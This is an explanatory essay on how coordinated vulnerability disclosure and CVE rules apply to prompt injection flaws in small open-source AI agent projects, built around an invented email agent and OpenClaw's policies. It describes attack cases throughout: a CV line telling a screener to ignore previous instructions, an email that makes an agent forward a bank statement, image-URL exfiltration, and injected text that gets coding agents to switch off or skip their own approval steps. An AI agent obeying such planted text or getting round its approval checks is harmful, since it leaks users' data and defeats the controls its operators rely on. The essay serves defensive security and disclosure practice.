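# Disclosing prompt injection flaws in small open-source AI agent projects

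## What does coordinated disclosure assume, and how do small agent projects differ?

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling security flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer, waits while the maintainer prepares a fix, and then publishes the details, normally on an agreed date. Researchers and software companies developed the practice over about three decades. They now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Many agents are open source, and some are the work of one unpaid person whose users are not technical. Whether coordinated disclosure suits such projects depends on what it assumes and on the kind of flaw reported.

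### Agents and prompt injection

An agent can take actions as well as produce text like a chatbot. OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that drew a very large following within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Its agents can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on the user's machine, read and write files, fetch web pages, schedule tasks and send messages through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the model chooses which tools to use and in what order.

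A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the results from its tools as text in a single input. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's text in that input, where the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has influenced the result without ever having access to the system.

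Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older software problem in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that language models allow no such repair, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and he advises developers to limit the damage a fooled model can do. On that advice, an agent should have no access to privileged tools while it processes email from strangers.

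The attacks also work inconsistently, so a maintainer who tries a reported injection once and sees nothing happen has learned little about whether the flaw is real. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an agent ordinary office tasks and planted malicious instructions in the data it would encounter. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model dates from October 2024, so neither figure describes a current agent. The variation between attempts is more likely to apply to current agents. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

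### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and trust boundaries

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, and its staff wrote the standard handbook on the subject, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). The guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A security policy here is a rule about who may do what, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Coding errors, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems can all cause vulnerabilities.

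A weakness is more general than a vulnerability. MITRE's *About CWE*, the introduction to a public catalogue of weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. For example, building database commands out of whatever a visitor types is a weakness. If the login page in version 2.3 of a product does this, and a stranger can use it to get in, the product has a vulnerability.

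A trust boundary is a point where software must check something before letting it through, because one side has less authority than the other. A login page is a familiar example. OpenClaw has several trust boundaries. A stranger who messages the agent must first complete a pairing step with an expiring code, and a command that is not on an allowlist (a list of commands approved in advance) needs the user's consent to run.

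Some reports about agents describe a boundary bypass, a flaw that lets an attacker past a control the software claims to enforce. Others are injection-only reports, which show that hostile text can steer the model but not that the attacker got past any control. Many injection-only reports stem from a design weakness, a risk that comes from the combination of what the agent may read and what it may do, and that no single code change removes. Security people disagree about whether a design weakness is a vulnerability, and the phrase "implicit security policy" allows either answer.

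### An invented example

Suppose one person writes and maintains an agent named Mailhand, unpaid, in the evenings. About 10,000 people run it on their own computers as a personal assistant. It reads their email, sends replies and can run commands, so a user can ask it to find this month's invoices and put them in a folder. Most users installed it by pasting a command from a video tutorial and have not visited the project's GitHub page since. Mailhand's one relevant control is that the user must click to approve any command outside a short allowlist.

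A project receives two reports. One shows that the approval step checks only the first command on a line, so a forbidden command placed after a permitted one runs without the user's approval. This bug is a boundary bypass, and a few lines of code can fix it.

The other report describes an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. The agent sometimes does so, and the user had allowed every action it takes: reading mail, opening a file and sending mail. This is an injection-only report, and it exposes a design weakness.

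### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Householder and colleagues divide the process into discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, though the phases can recur or fall out of order. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* contains the current version and sets out who does what in each phase. The "vendor" receives the report and prepares the patch, and the "deployer" installs it. Mailhand's vendor is one person, and its deployers are 10,000 private individuals. The approval bug would go through the process roughly as follows.

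The finder writes to the maintainer through a private channel, such as a security email address, and describes how to reproduce the flaw. If nobody answers, or if the flaw affects several products, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or which applied to a given flaw. Their survey covered large developers and public registries, where finders often have too many addresses to choose from, whereas a small project may have none.

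In triage, the next step, the maintainer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and decides what to do first. Many projects express severity as a CVSS score, a rating from 0 to 10 computed from how an attacker exploits the flaw and what it affects. OpenClaw, which has several maintainers and a named head of security, aims to respond to critical reports within 24 hours and fix the flaws within seven days. It gives low priority to reports that lack reproduction steps, demonstrated impact or advice on a remedy. Mailhand's maintainer could easily adopt these rules but does not have OpenClaw's staff.

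Meanwhile the report is under embargo, meaning that those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. The time limit ranges from 14 days on some open-source security mailing lists (Dahlman, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*) to the 90 days that Google's researchers allow.

The maintainer then writes and tests a patch, the finder ideally confirms that it works, and the maintainer releases it as a numbered version, such as Mailhand 1.4.2. Open source complicates this step because anyone can read the code change. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, considers a public source patch usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when nothing marks the change as a security fix.

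The release comes with an advisory, a notice that tells people which versions are affected, what an attacker could do and which version fixes the flaw. A maintainer can publish one on GitHub, where it receives its own GHSA identifier, with or without a CVE identifier. A CVE identifier is a public number that scanners and security teams use to refer to the same vulnerability. It comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign these numbers within a stated scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA ideally publishes the CVE record as part of the first public disclosure. The programme requires no particular disclosure policy, so a flaw can receive a number after a long embargo or none at all.

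Finally, users install version 1.4.2. Tim Willis of Project Zero writes that a vulnerability is fixed for end users only when they have downloaded and installed the update (Willis, 2025).

### How the practice arose

Private reporting had a poor reputation in the 1990s because software companies ignored researchers' reports and sometimes threatened legal action. The Bugtraq mailing list, founded in 1993, instead published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded, a practice known as full disclosure. CERT/CC chose a compromise between the two. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October of that year CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, even if there was no patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period, but CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if, for example,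 attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the open publication of flaws "information anarchy" and urged researchers to stop arming attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied that November in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), which described Microsoft as leading a campaign to restrict the flow of vulnerability information. In January 2007 he gave the economic case more fully in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argued that flaws hurt users far more than they hurt the company that sold the software, so the company treats them as a public relations problem and patches only when publicity makes the problem acute. He approved of giving vendors a head start, then known as "responsible disclosure" and now as coordinated disclosure, but only as long as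 they still faced the threat of full publication.

That reasoning is about firms with customers and a reputation to lose. It is much less clear what the threat achieves against a volunteer, who may lack time rather than motivation.

Fixed deadlines made Schneier's threat routine. Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and according to Google Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now publishes a flaw after 90 days if the vendor hasn't fixed it. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix to give users time to update. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the team's reports, and the team had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch.

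Most of the recipients are companies the size of Apple, Samsung and Microsoft, so the success rate is weak evidence about volunteers. One exception is the open-source font library FreeType. Its small group of developers fixed four reported flaws in 2026, each within four days, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. A small team can therefore be quick when a report concerns ordinary library code.

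### Five assumptions

By 2017 Householder and colleagues were already warning that some assumptions behind the practice no longer held. Their worry was hardware. Patching an office computer is fairly easy, while patching the router in every customer's home, or a hospital's MRI machine, is not. Small agent projects put pressure on the practice from another side. For coordinated disclosure to protect anyone, five things have to be true:

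1. Someone is there to answer the report.
2. The flaw can be fixed.
3. The fix belongs to a numbered version of the software.
4. Users learn of that version and install it.
5. Secrecy delays attackers in the meantime.

Mailhand strains all of them to some degree, and the two reports do not strain them equally.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone will receive the report and act on it. The CERT guide lists unreachable vendors and participants who stop replying among the things that go wrong, and notes that small or new vendors often have no team for receiving reports. Mailhand has only its maintainer. If the maintainer is ill or has lost interest, a private report goes unread and the embargo protects nobody. A coordinator could keep trying to reach the maintainer and suggest workarounds to users, but could not release a new version from the maintainer's account. This difficulty is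 the same for both reports.

Unlike the approval bug, the bank-statement email has no straightforward fix. The maintainer could mark incoming mail as untrusted, filter suspicious phrases or switch to a model that resists injection better, but each of these would only make the attack less likely to succeed. Preventing the agent from opening files or sending messages while it reads strangers' mail would close the route, but it would also remove a good part of what people installed Mailhand to do. Coordinated disclosure allows mitigations that fall short of a patch, but an embargo normally ends when the fix is ready, and here a fix may never be ready. When a vendor declines to issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the report with the label "WontFix". That rule puts pressure on a vendor who could do better, but it is harder to see what it accomplishes when nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

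A version number may also not be enough to identify who is at risk. It is enough for the approval bug, which affects versions before 1.4.2. But whether the bank-statement email succeeds also depends on which accounts the user has connected and which model Mailhand calls. That model may run on another company's servers and change without a new release of Mailhand, so two people with the same version can face quite different risks. Longpre and colleagues found the same problem among large developers, who told them they need to know the model, its version and how it was accessed before they can fix a flaw. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

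A fix or warning also has to reach Mailhand's 10,000 users. In a large organisation, a security team runs scanners that match installed software against CVE identifiers. A person who uses Mailhand at home has to come across the advisory, understand it and act on it, unless the software updates itself. Even for the biggest vendors' products, it is hard to observe when a fix reaches users. As of 3 November 2026, Project Zero's tracker lists the date on which a fix first protected a known user device as "Unknown" for most of the year's fixed reports. In the case of the bank-statement email, there may be nothing to install. A notice could ask users to disconnect their files or their mail, but they would then have to decide how they want to use the assistant.

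Secrecy delays attackers only if they do not already know about the flaw. Google Project Zero cites growing evidence that attackers find or acquire many of the same flaws as researchers do. In an extreme case in 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Linux has company-paid developers and an established system for private warnings, so the case is no guide to how fast a solo maintainer could respond. But an outsider can end any project's embargo, large or small, by publishing the same flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes the maintainer Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the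 end of embargoes and now simply merges and releases his fixes, leaving unneeded details out of the notes that accompany the code.

If the approval bug in Mailhand is kept secret, an attacker has to find the error in the source code. Keeping the report on the bank-statement email private would hide only one wording that worked, and perhaps how often it worked. Indirect injection is already widely known, and anyone can see from Mailhand's feature list that it reads mail, opens files and sends messages.

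## Is a prompt injection flaw a vulnerability?

When a maintainer accepts a report as a vulnerability, the finder can expect a fix and users can expect an advisory, but a maintainer who considers the same report expected behaviour can close it the same day. Mailhand's approval bug is easy to accept as a vulnerability. The email that gets the agent to forward a bank statement is harder to classify, because all of Mailhand's code worked as its maintainer intended. Security people have argued about such cases since at least 2025, and their answers give the maintainer different duties, even before anyone asks whether the flaw meets the criteria for a CVE identifier.

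### Thacker and Miessler

Joseph Thacker, who hunts for flaws in AI products for bounties, used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), he argued that injection is usually only the delivery mechanism, and that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection. The 95% figure is his impression, not a count.

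His examples use an application that lets people chat with their email, so they apply to Mailhand almost unchanged. An attacker sends an email containing instructions for the AI, and the user later asks for a summary of the inbox. The model can then leak the summary by putting it in the web address of an image, which the user's browser fetches from the attacker's server as soon as the answer appears. It can also email the summary to the attacker, or request a page from the attacker's site with the summary in the address.

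Each route needs its own fix. The application can refuse to load images from unknown sites, ask the user before it sends any message, and fetch only web addresses that the user supplied. Thacker complains that some companies treat reports as duplicates because they all mention "prompt injection". In this example, a company that fixed one route and closed the other reports would leave two routes open. He asks finders to name a report after its effect, such as unauthorised email sending.

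On this view, the flaw in the bank-statement report is that Mailhand sends mail without asking, which its maintainer can change. But people who installed Mailhand to answer their mail would then have to approve every reply, and someone who clicks "approve" 40 times a day may stop reading what they approve. Still, Thacker's method gives the maintainer a specific feature to decide about instead of a general complaint about language models.

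Thacker makes an exception for the remaining 5%, where he would call the injection itself a vulnerability. For example, a model might read a company's security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker could plant text in the logs telling it to ignore a real attack. There is no later step to guard, because the model's judgement is the product. Having a person check every log entry would make the model unnecessary. The recruiter's CV screener has the same problem, and so would Mailhand if a user relied on it to say which messages were scams.

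His friend Daniel Miessler, also a security specialist, disagreed, first in private and then publicly in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He compares an application that uses a language model to a Pope who has to walk through crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even though the job requires it and his guards accept it. Miessler argues that a model's inability to tell instructions from data likewise adds to the system's total risk, whether or not anyone can patch it. He also worries that people who call the problem inherent will stop looking for designs that avoid it.

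Miessler's other argument is about consistency. Everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, he writes, and prompt injection deserves the same label because both arise when a system confuses data with commands. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the entry he cites for SQL injection, CWE-89, belongs to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. By that standard prompt injection is a weakness too, and the vulnerability would be something more specific, such as Mailhand forwarding files to strangers. Two weeks after Miessler's essay, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that people who relied on the comparison were putting their systems at risk, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Miessler concedes in a note that prompt injection is the worse problem.

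The two men disagree less about how to handle a report than about whether to call the flaw a vulnerability. Miessler accepts that a bounty programme should ask for a specific attack and a demonstrated impact, because such programmes exist to deal with specific, acute problems. He wants the engineers responsible for the whole product to keep track of the wider risk. A company can give those jobs to separate teams, but Mailhand's maintainer has to do both. The maintainer could reasonably close a report that shows only that the model follows a stranger's instructions, while still treating Mailhand's ability to read mail from strangers and send files as an open problem.

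### Is the model at fault?

Thacker and Miessler say little about who is responsible for the flaw. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* places the fault in the application, though Mailhand's maintainer might feel that it lies with the model, which another company trained. The paper compares the model to a database under SQL injection. The database answers the queries it receives, as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let a stranger write them. A model that follows a hostile prompt is likewise doing ordinary inference, and the application has failed to control what goes in or what happens next.

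NVIDIA proposes two questions for anyone who wants to register a flaw against a model. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that a public identifier would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. Poisoning leaves a particular compromised file that people can identify and stop using.

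By this reasoning, the bank-statement flaw belongs to Mailhand. That is partly fair, since the maintainer decided that the model could read mail, open files and send messages without asking, and nobody else can change Mailhand's defaults. But the choice of model also matters. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of advice for its users, cites a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Mailhand's maintainer could not easily write code that reduced the success rate by the same factor of 17.

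The same page cites attack success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. A better model makes an attack less likely to work, and the company that trains it deserves some of the credit or blame. But no model yet resists attacks well enough for Mailhand's maintainer to let it send files unsupervised.

### Three kinds of report

Much of the disagreement comes from using the term "prompt injection" for reports that show quite different things. A maintainer can sort these reports by what the finder has demonstrated.

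| What the finder shows | Example in Mailhand | What would fix it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: hostile text changes what the model writes or decides | A hidden line makes the model describe a scam as a genuine bill | Training and filtering make it rarer; no known fix removes it | The model's developer, mainly |
| Design weakness: the agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to act or send | An email makes the agent forward a bank statement | Removing part of the combination, or asking the user before the risky step | The maintainer, by changing defaults; the user, by changing settings |
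| Boundary bypass: code fails to enforce a control it claims to have | A forbidden command runs because it follows a permitted one | A code change | The maintainer |

The first two rows are both injection-only reports, but a maintainer can do much more about the design weakness.

To steer the model, the maintainer can tell it to ignore instructions in incoming mail and mark where a stranger's text begins and ends. Thacker recommends both but says attackers can usually get round them. OpenClaw puts such markers around web pages, emails and documents. It also removes certain character sequences that some self-hosted models treat as the start of a new message, so that an attacker cannot disguise text in a web page as the system's own instructions. Removing these sequences fixes a specific trick, so a report of that trick would be useful, but a report that the model followed another polite request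 would add very little.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison gave the best-known account of the design weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned that an attacker can steal a user's data when an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Mailhand has all three features because its users want them. Removing any one of them stops the theft, and a check in ordinary code when the agent sends data can also stop it. David C recommends such checks in his NCSC article and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model has direct access to every tool it can call.

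OpenClaw's advice shows how much of this work can fall to the user. OpenClaw suggests a separate "reader" agent without tools, which summarises a stranger's email and passes only the summary to the main agent. For Gmail, the user has to direct incoming mail to the reader, remove the reader's tools, and restrict which agents may message each other, since by default every agent may message every other. The user also has to switch on the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. Even then, the summary might contain a hostile instruction. Someone who installed an agent from a video tutorial is unlikely to do any of this. If Mailhand's maintainer wanted 10,000 people to have a reader agent, they would have to build it in and turn it on by default.

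A boundary bypass can also start with an injection. OpenClaw gives its agent a tool for editing the program's own configuration. A guard is meant to stop the model from changing protected settings, but it missed some, including the sandbox rules and the login settings for the gateway, OpenClaw's central server process. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, a copy of the advisory from April 2026, a model under an attacker's influence could save changes to those settings. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the report, rated it medium and fixed the guard. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001* describes the same kind of bypass in versions before 2026.4.20. A further advisory from May, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), has a high rating. In it, the maintainers call the guard the explicit boundary between the model and the operator, the person who runs the agent. These cases fit Thacker's account well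 because injection delivered the attack and the bug was in the guard.

Some reports don't fit neatly into one category. OpenClaw used to copy the name of its working folder into the model's system prompt, the part of the input that carries the developer's instructions. An attacker who could choose the folder's name could place text there. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) gives this flaw a CVSS score of 8.6 out of 10. OpenClaw did the same with the topic and description of Slack channels, and NVD's *CVE-2026-24764*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes the effect as an increase in the "injection surface". In both cases, the code presented a stranger's text as more trustworthy than it was. No login or sandbox failed, and any harm still depended on the model acting on the text. But a maintainer can correct the code in a few lines and publish a version number for the fix,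 which may explain why these flaws went through the normal process when other injection reports did not.

### What vendors accepted in the "Takedown" study

The best evidence on how vendors sort such reports comes from coding agents. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used ones by recording the messages between agent and model and studying the agents' code. They found at least one way for an outsider to inject text into each agent. Without the user approving anything, they could then run any command on the user's machine in five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on it in four.

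Two of their attacks got past an agent's approval step because the design let the model it was meant to restrain control it. One agent kept its approval setting in a file inside the project folder, where it could edit files without asking. An attacker could use a web page to instruct the agent to switch approval off in that file and then run a command. Another agent let the model decide whether each command needed approval, so the attacker injected text instructing the model to answer no.

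Lee and colleagues list 15 issues that they reported to vendors. Vendors had fixed two of them, each with a CVE identifier, when the paper was written. Lee and colleagues count two more as duplicates in the text but mark three in the table. The other ten have the status "reported", which could mean that the vendor was still working on them. The list leaves out an unstated number of issues that vendors dismissed as intended behaviour. They did so mainly because the user sets off the attack, for example by asking the agent to read a web page. Lee and colleagues reply that searching the web and downloading code are ordinary uses of a coding agent, and that the consequences are severe.

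Both issues that received identifiers were errors in how the agent parsed commands, much like Mailhand's approval bug. In one, an attacker could hide a second command behind a line break. Other parsing errors on the list had no fix yet, so a clear boundary bypass did not guarantee a quick response. Some of the other unfixed issues were closer to missing safeguards than to broken ones. For example, one agent fetched web pages without asking and let its tools read and write files outside the project folder.

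The numbers are small, and Lee and colleagues anonymised the agents. Five of the eight are open source, but the study does not indicate whether one person maintains any of them. The vendors' reasoning probably does carry over to small projects, because it takes no effort to adopt. Mailhand's maintainer could also reply that the user asked the agent to read the email.

### OpenClaw's scope rule

OpenClaw has had to state in writing when it counts a prompt injection flaw as a vulnerability, and it changed that policy within weeks. The project is far better staffed than Mailhand, but like a smaller project, it has no bug bounty and no budget for paying finders.

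OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026), a file in its code repository, sets out what finders should report. Its "Out of Scope" heading dates from 30 January 2026. An early version of the list under that heading had three entries: exposing OpenClaw to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". Read literally, the last entry excluded any report involving prompt injection, even one where the injected text got the agent out of its sandbox.

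On 8 February Jamieson O'Reilly, the head of security, added a link from the policy to the project's trust page. There OpenClaw describes a security programme for the whole project, says that "Nothing is out of scope", and includes direct and indirect injection among the risks it will study. The policy still excluded prompt injection. Both statements can hold, because the trust page mostly lists components for the team to review, such as the phone apps and the add-on marketplace, while the policy governs which reports lead to action. A finder who followed the link would have had little chance of working out that the two pages served different purposes.

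By 24 February the policy contained two different rules. In a new list of common false positives, OpenClaw rejected injection chains "without a boundary bypass", while the exclusions further down still covered all prompt injection attacks. In a later version, OpenClaw excluded only injection that did not bypass a policy, login or sandbox, because the model is not a "trusted principal", meaning that nobody should rely on it to uphold a rule. Security has to come from things around the model, such as logins, tool permissions, sandboxes and approval steps, and an injection counts as a vulnerability when it bypasses one of them.

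The maintainers had never strictly applied the original exclusion. They published the folder-name advisory on 18 February, when the policy still ruled out prompt injection entirely. The new wording brought the policy closer to what they were already doing and removed the risk that someone would close a serious report because its title contained the words "prompt injection".

The narrower rule still applies in OpenClaw's current official documentation, *Security trust model*, which lists injection-only chains among "Common findings closed as no-action". What counts as a vulnerability under this rule depends heavily on default settings. The trust page says commands outside an allowlist are blocked until the user approves them. According to the trust model, however, an agent with a single trusted user runs commands on the user's machine without an approval prompt by default, and OpenClaw calls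 this intentional. If an email persuades such an agent to run a destructive command, it has bypassed nothing, because there was no approval step. The same email would support a valid report if the user had switched approvals on and the agent ran the command anyway.

### Is it a good rule for a small project?

The rule's main advantage is that a maintainer can check the claims that meet it. For the fastest handling, OpenClaw asks for the file, function and lines at fault, the version tested, a working demonstration and an explanation of which documented boundary the attack crosses. One person could check the Mailhand approval bug against those requirements in an evening and get the same result every time. Tests of an injection-only report may give different results from one attempt to the next, as CAISI's repeated trials showed.

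Injection-only reports can also continue indefinitely. If Mailhand's maintainer blocks one wording of the bank-statement email, the finder can send another, and each will look like a new discovery. The researcher Michael Bargury goes further and argues against reporting each injection privately. OpenClaw already complains about the volume of AI-generated scanner findings. An unpaid maintainer who spends three evenings on rewordings has less time for the approval bug, which a patch would fix.

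Sending a user's bank statement to a stranger does the same harm whether or not the attack crossed a documented boundary. The attack may also have violated a policy. The CERT guide's definition of a vulnerability includes implicit policies, and Mailhand's users surely assume that their assistant won't send their bank statements to strangers. The maintainer would presumably agree with them.

OpenClaw's own threat model strengthens the objection. It describes most failures as cases in which someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked, rather than as exotic exploits. Many of these failures involve no bypass, so a rule based on documented boundaries may exclude much of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

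OpenClaw's rule also favors projects that claim to enforce few controls. OpenClaw documents several, so finders have several things to test. Mailhand claims to enforce only one, its approval step for commands. Under the rule, its maintainer could close almost every report about stolen mail or files, and could close the rest by removing the approval step and describing the result as intended. This can happen without bad faith, because a maintainer who never thought about outgoing mail would have set no boundary there, and no report about it would count as valid.

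A project can close a report and still warn users about the risk. OpenClaw rejects most reports of prompt injection, yet it publishes long and fairly frank advice on the subject. But that advice is written for readers who can edit configuration files, and it describes the danger in general terms. A Mailhand user would not learn from such advice that someone had already made the agent forward a bank statement.

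The rule is reasonable for deciding which reports need urgent attention, but much less useful for judging whether users are safe. A solo maintainer could keep most of its benefit by treating the first convincing report of each attack route differently from later ones. The first bank-statement email shows that Mailhand can send messages without the user's knowledge, which is a reason to add a confirmation step before sending. That step then becomes a boundary. If a later email gets a message sent without confirmation, it has bypassed the boundary, and the maintainer has a bug to fix. If it only makes the confirmation box appear, the maintainer can close the report.

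## When can such a flaw receive a CVE identifier?

A CNA decides whether a flaw receives a CVE identifier, even if Mailhand's maintainer has closed the report. The CNA applies the CVE Program's rules, not the project's security policy. Version 4.2.0 of those rules has been in force since 25 August 2026. Most of the tests for a vulnerability set out what CNAs "should" do, which the programme defines as a recommendation, so two CNAs can disagree about the same flaw without breaking a rule.

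### Is it a vulnerability under the rules?

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They add the CERT guide's wording about violating an explicit or implicit security policy. The email that makes Mailhand forward a bank statement plainly harms confidentiality. The definition doesn't require the attacker to cross a documented boundary, so it is broader than the rule OpenClaw uses to sort its reports.

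A CNA then looks at what the "supplier" (whoever makes the product) has concluded. Under rule 4.1.1, if the supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree. No matching rule applies when the supplier denies it. Mailhand's maintainer can therefore more or less secure an identifier by accepting a report, but can't prevent one by rejecting it.

Rule 4.1.2 excludes behaviour that has no security impact. Examples of an impact are more access for the attacker, a less available system, or some other violation of security policy. The approval bug qualifies because a forbidden command runs, and the bank-statement email qualifies too. A CNA could reasonably decline to assign an identifier for the hidden line that makes Mailhand describe a scam as a genuine bill, since the attacker has altered a summary but gained no access, and any loss depends on the user paying.

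Under rule 4.1.9, a CNA counting vulnerabilities should consider whether a developer could fix each one independently. Thacker's email application had three leaks, each with its own fix, so a CNA would count three vulnerabilities. Twenty wordings of the bank-statement email would count as one, because a single confirmation step before sending would deal with all of them. If the CNA can't tell whether two issues can be fixed independently, it should assign one identifier. A maintainer who fears an endless series of rewordings would do better to rely on this rule than to refuse every injection report.

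Hundreds of agents may use the same model, and they could in principle share one vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, each vulnerable agent gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the model, and a single identifier covers them all if there is not. A developer can use a language model fairly safely by giving it no tools, or by checking its actions in ordinary code, so Mailhand would get its own identifier. The rules also forbid CNAs to base their decision solely on the type of technology, so a CNA may not turn Mailhand away merely because it uses AI.

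### Insecure defaults and imperfect defences

The bank-statement email is still a hard case, because two rules that the programme revised in August pull in different directions.

Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, including defaults that allow direct exploitation and defaults whose security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. The CNA should consider the documentation, what people generally know, and how they commonly use the product. By default, Mailhand sends mail without asking, and most of its users followed a video tutorial and have probably never thought about what a stranger's email could set off. The reported behaviour is therefore a vulnerability under this rule, and changing the default would fix it.

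The rule has an exception for defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known", which a CNA may decide are not vulnerabilities. OpenClaw could claim this exception for its default of running commands without an approval prompt, but its trust page and its trust model describe that default differently, so a CNA might well question whether it is consistently documented. Under the rules, CNAs also should not call the result a vulnerability if Mailhand came with a confirmation step and a user knowingly switched it off.

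Rule 4.1.6 concerns defences that everyone knows are imperfect, such as software that tries to detect attacks. Getting past one should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or this particular implementation has a bug. Suppose Mailhand's maintainer adds a filter for hostile emails, and a finder words the bank-statement email so that the filter misses it. A report titled "bypass of Mailhand's injection filter" should fail under 4.1.6, but a report of the same attack titled "Mailhand sends files to strangers by default" has a good case under 4.1.3.

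It makes more sense to apply 4.1.6 to reports that show only that an attacker can steer the agent, and 4.1.3 to reports about what the agent may do once steered. If 4.1.6 always took precedence, on the grounds that a model's own resistance to injection is an imperfect defence that every successful injection gets past, it would excuse an agent with no other protection. That is the sort of default that 4.1.3 is about. The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques is more open to dispute, because the rule sets no threshold. Attackers who adapt already beat leading defences most of the time, and a finder could fairly ask how much worse a defence would have to be to count as fundamentally ineffective.

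A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people have a common name for the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Under that rule, the bank-statement email probably qualifies if the finder reports it as an insecure default. The approval bug qualifies easily because Mailhand's code checked commands against an allowlist incorrectly, and that technique is not inherently imperfect.

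### The AI working group's playbook

The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance. It formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record that in December a member of the board, which governs the programme, called the matter urgent. The member warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might shape the scope of AI CVEs and produce inconsistent results.

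Early on, the group suggested separating two kinds of prompt injection. Zafran reports that the group considered cases that amount to evading detection generally unsuitable for an identifier, while cases that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, could qualify. This distinction is close to the one between 4.1.6 and 4.1.3, and the theft of a bank statement would be among the cases that could qualify.

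The group brought a draft playbook to the Board on 1 October 2025. It was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group thought most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is also NVIDIA's position. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. It had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

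As of early December 2026, the programme does not appear to have published either. The August rules don't mention prompt injection, so a CNA that receives the Mailhand report has to rely on the general provisions and its own judgement.

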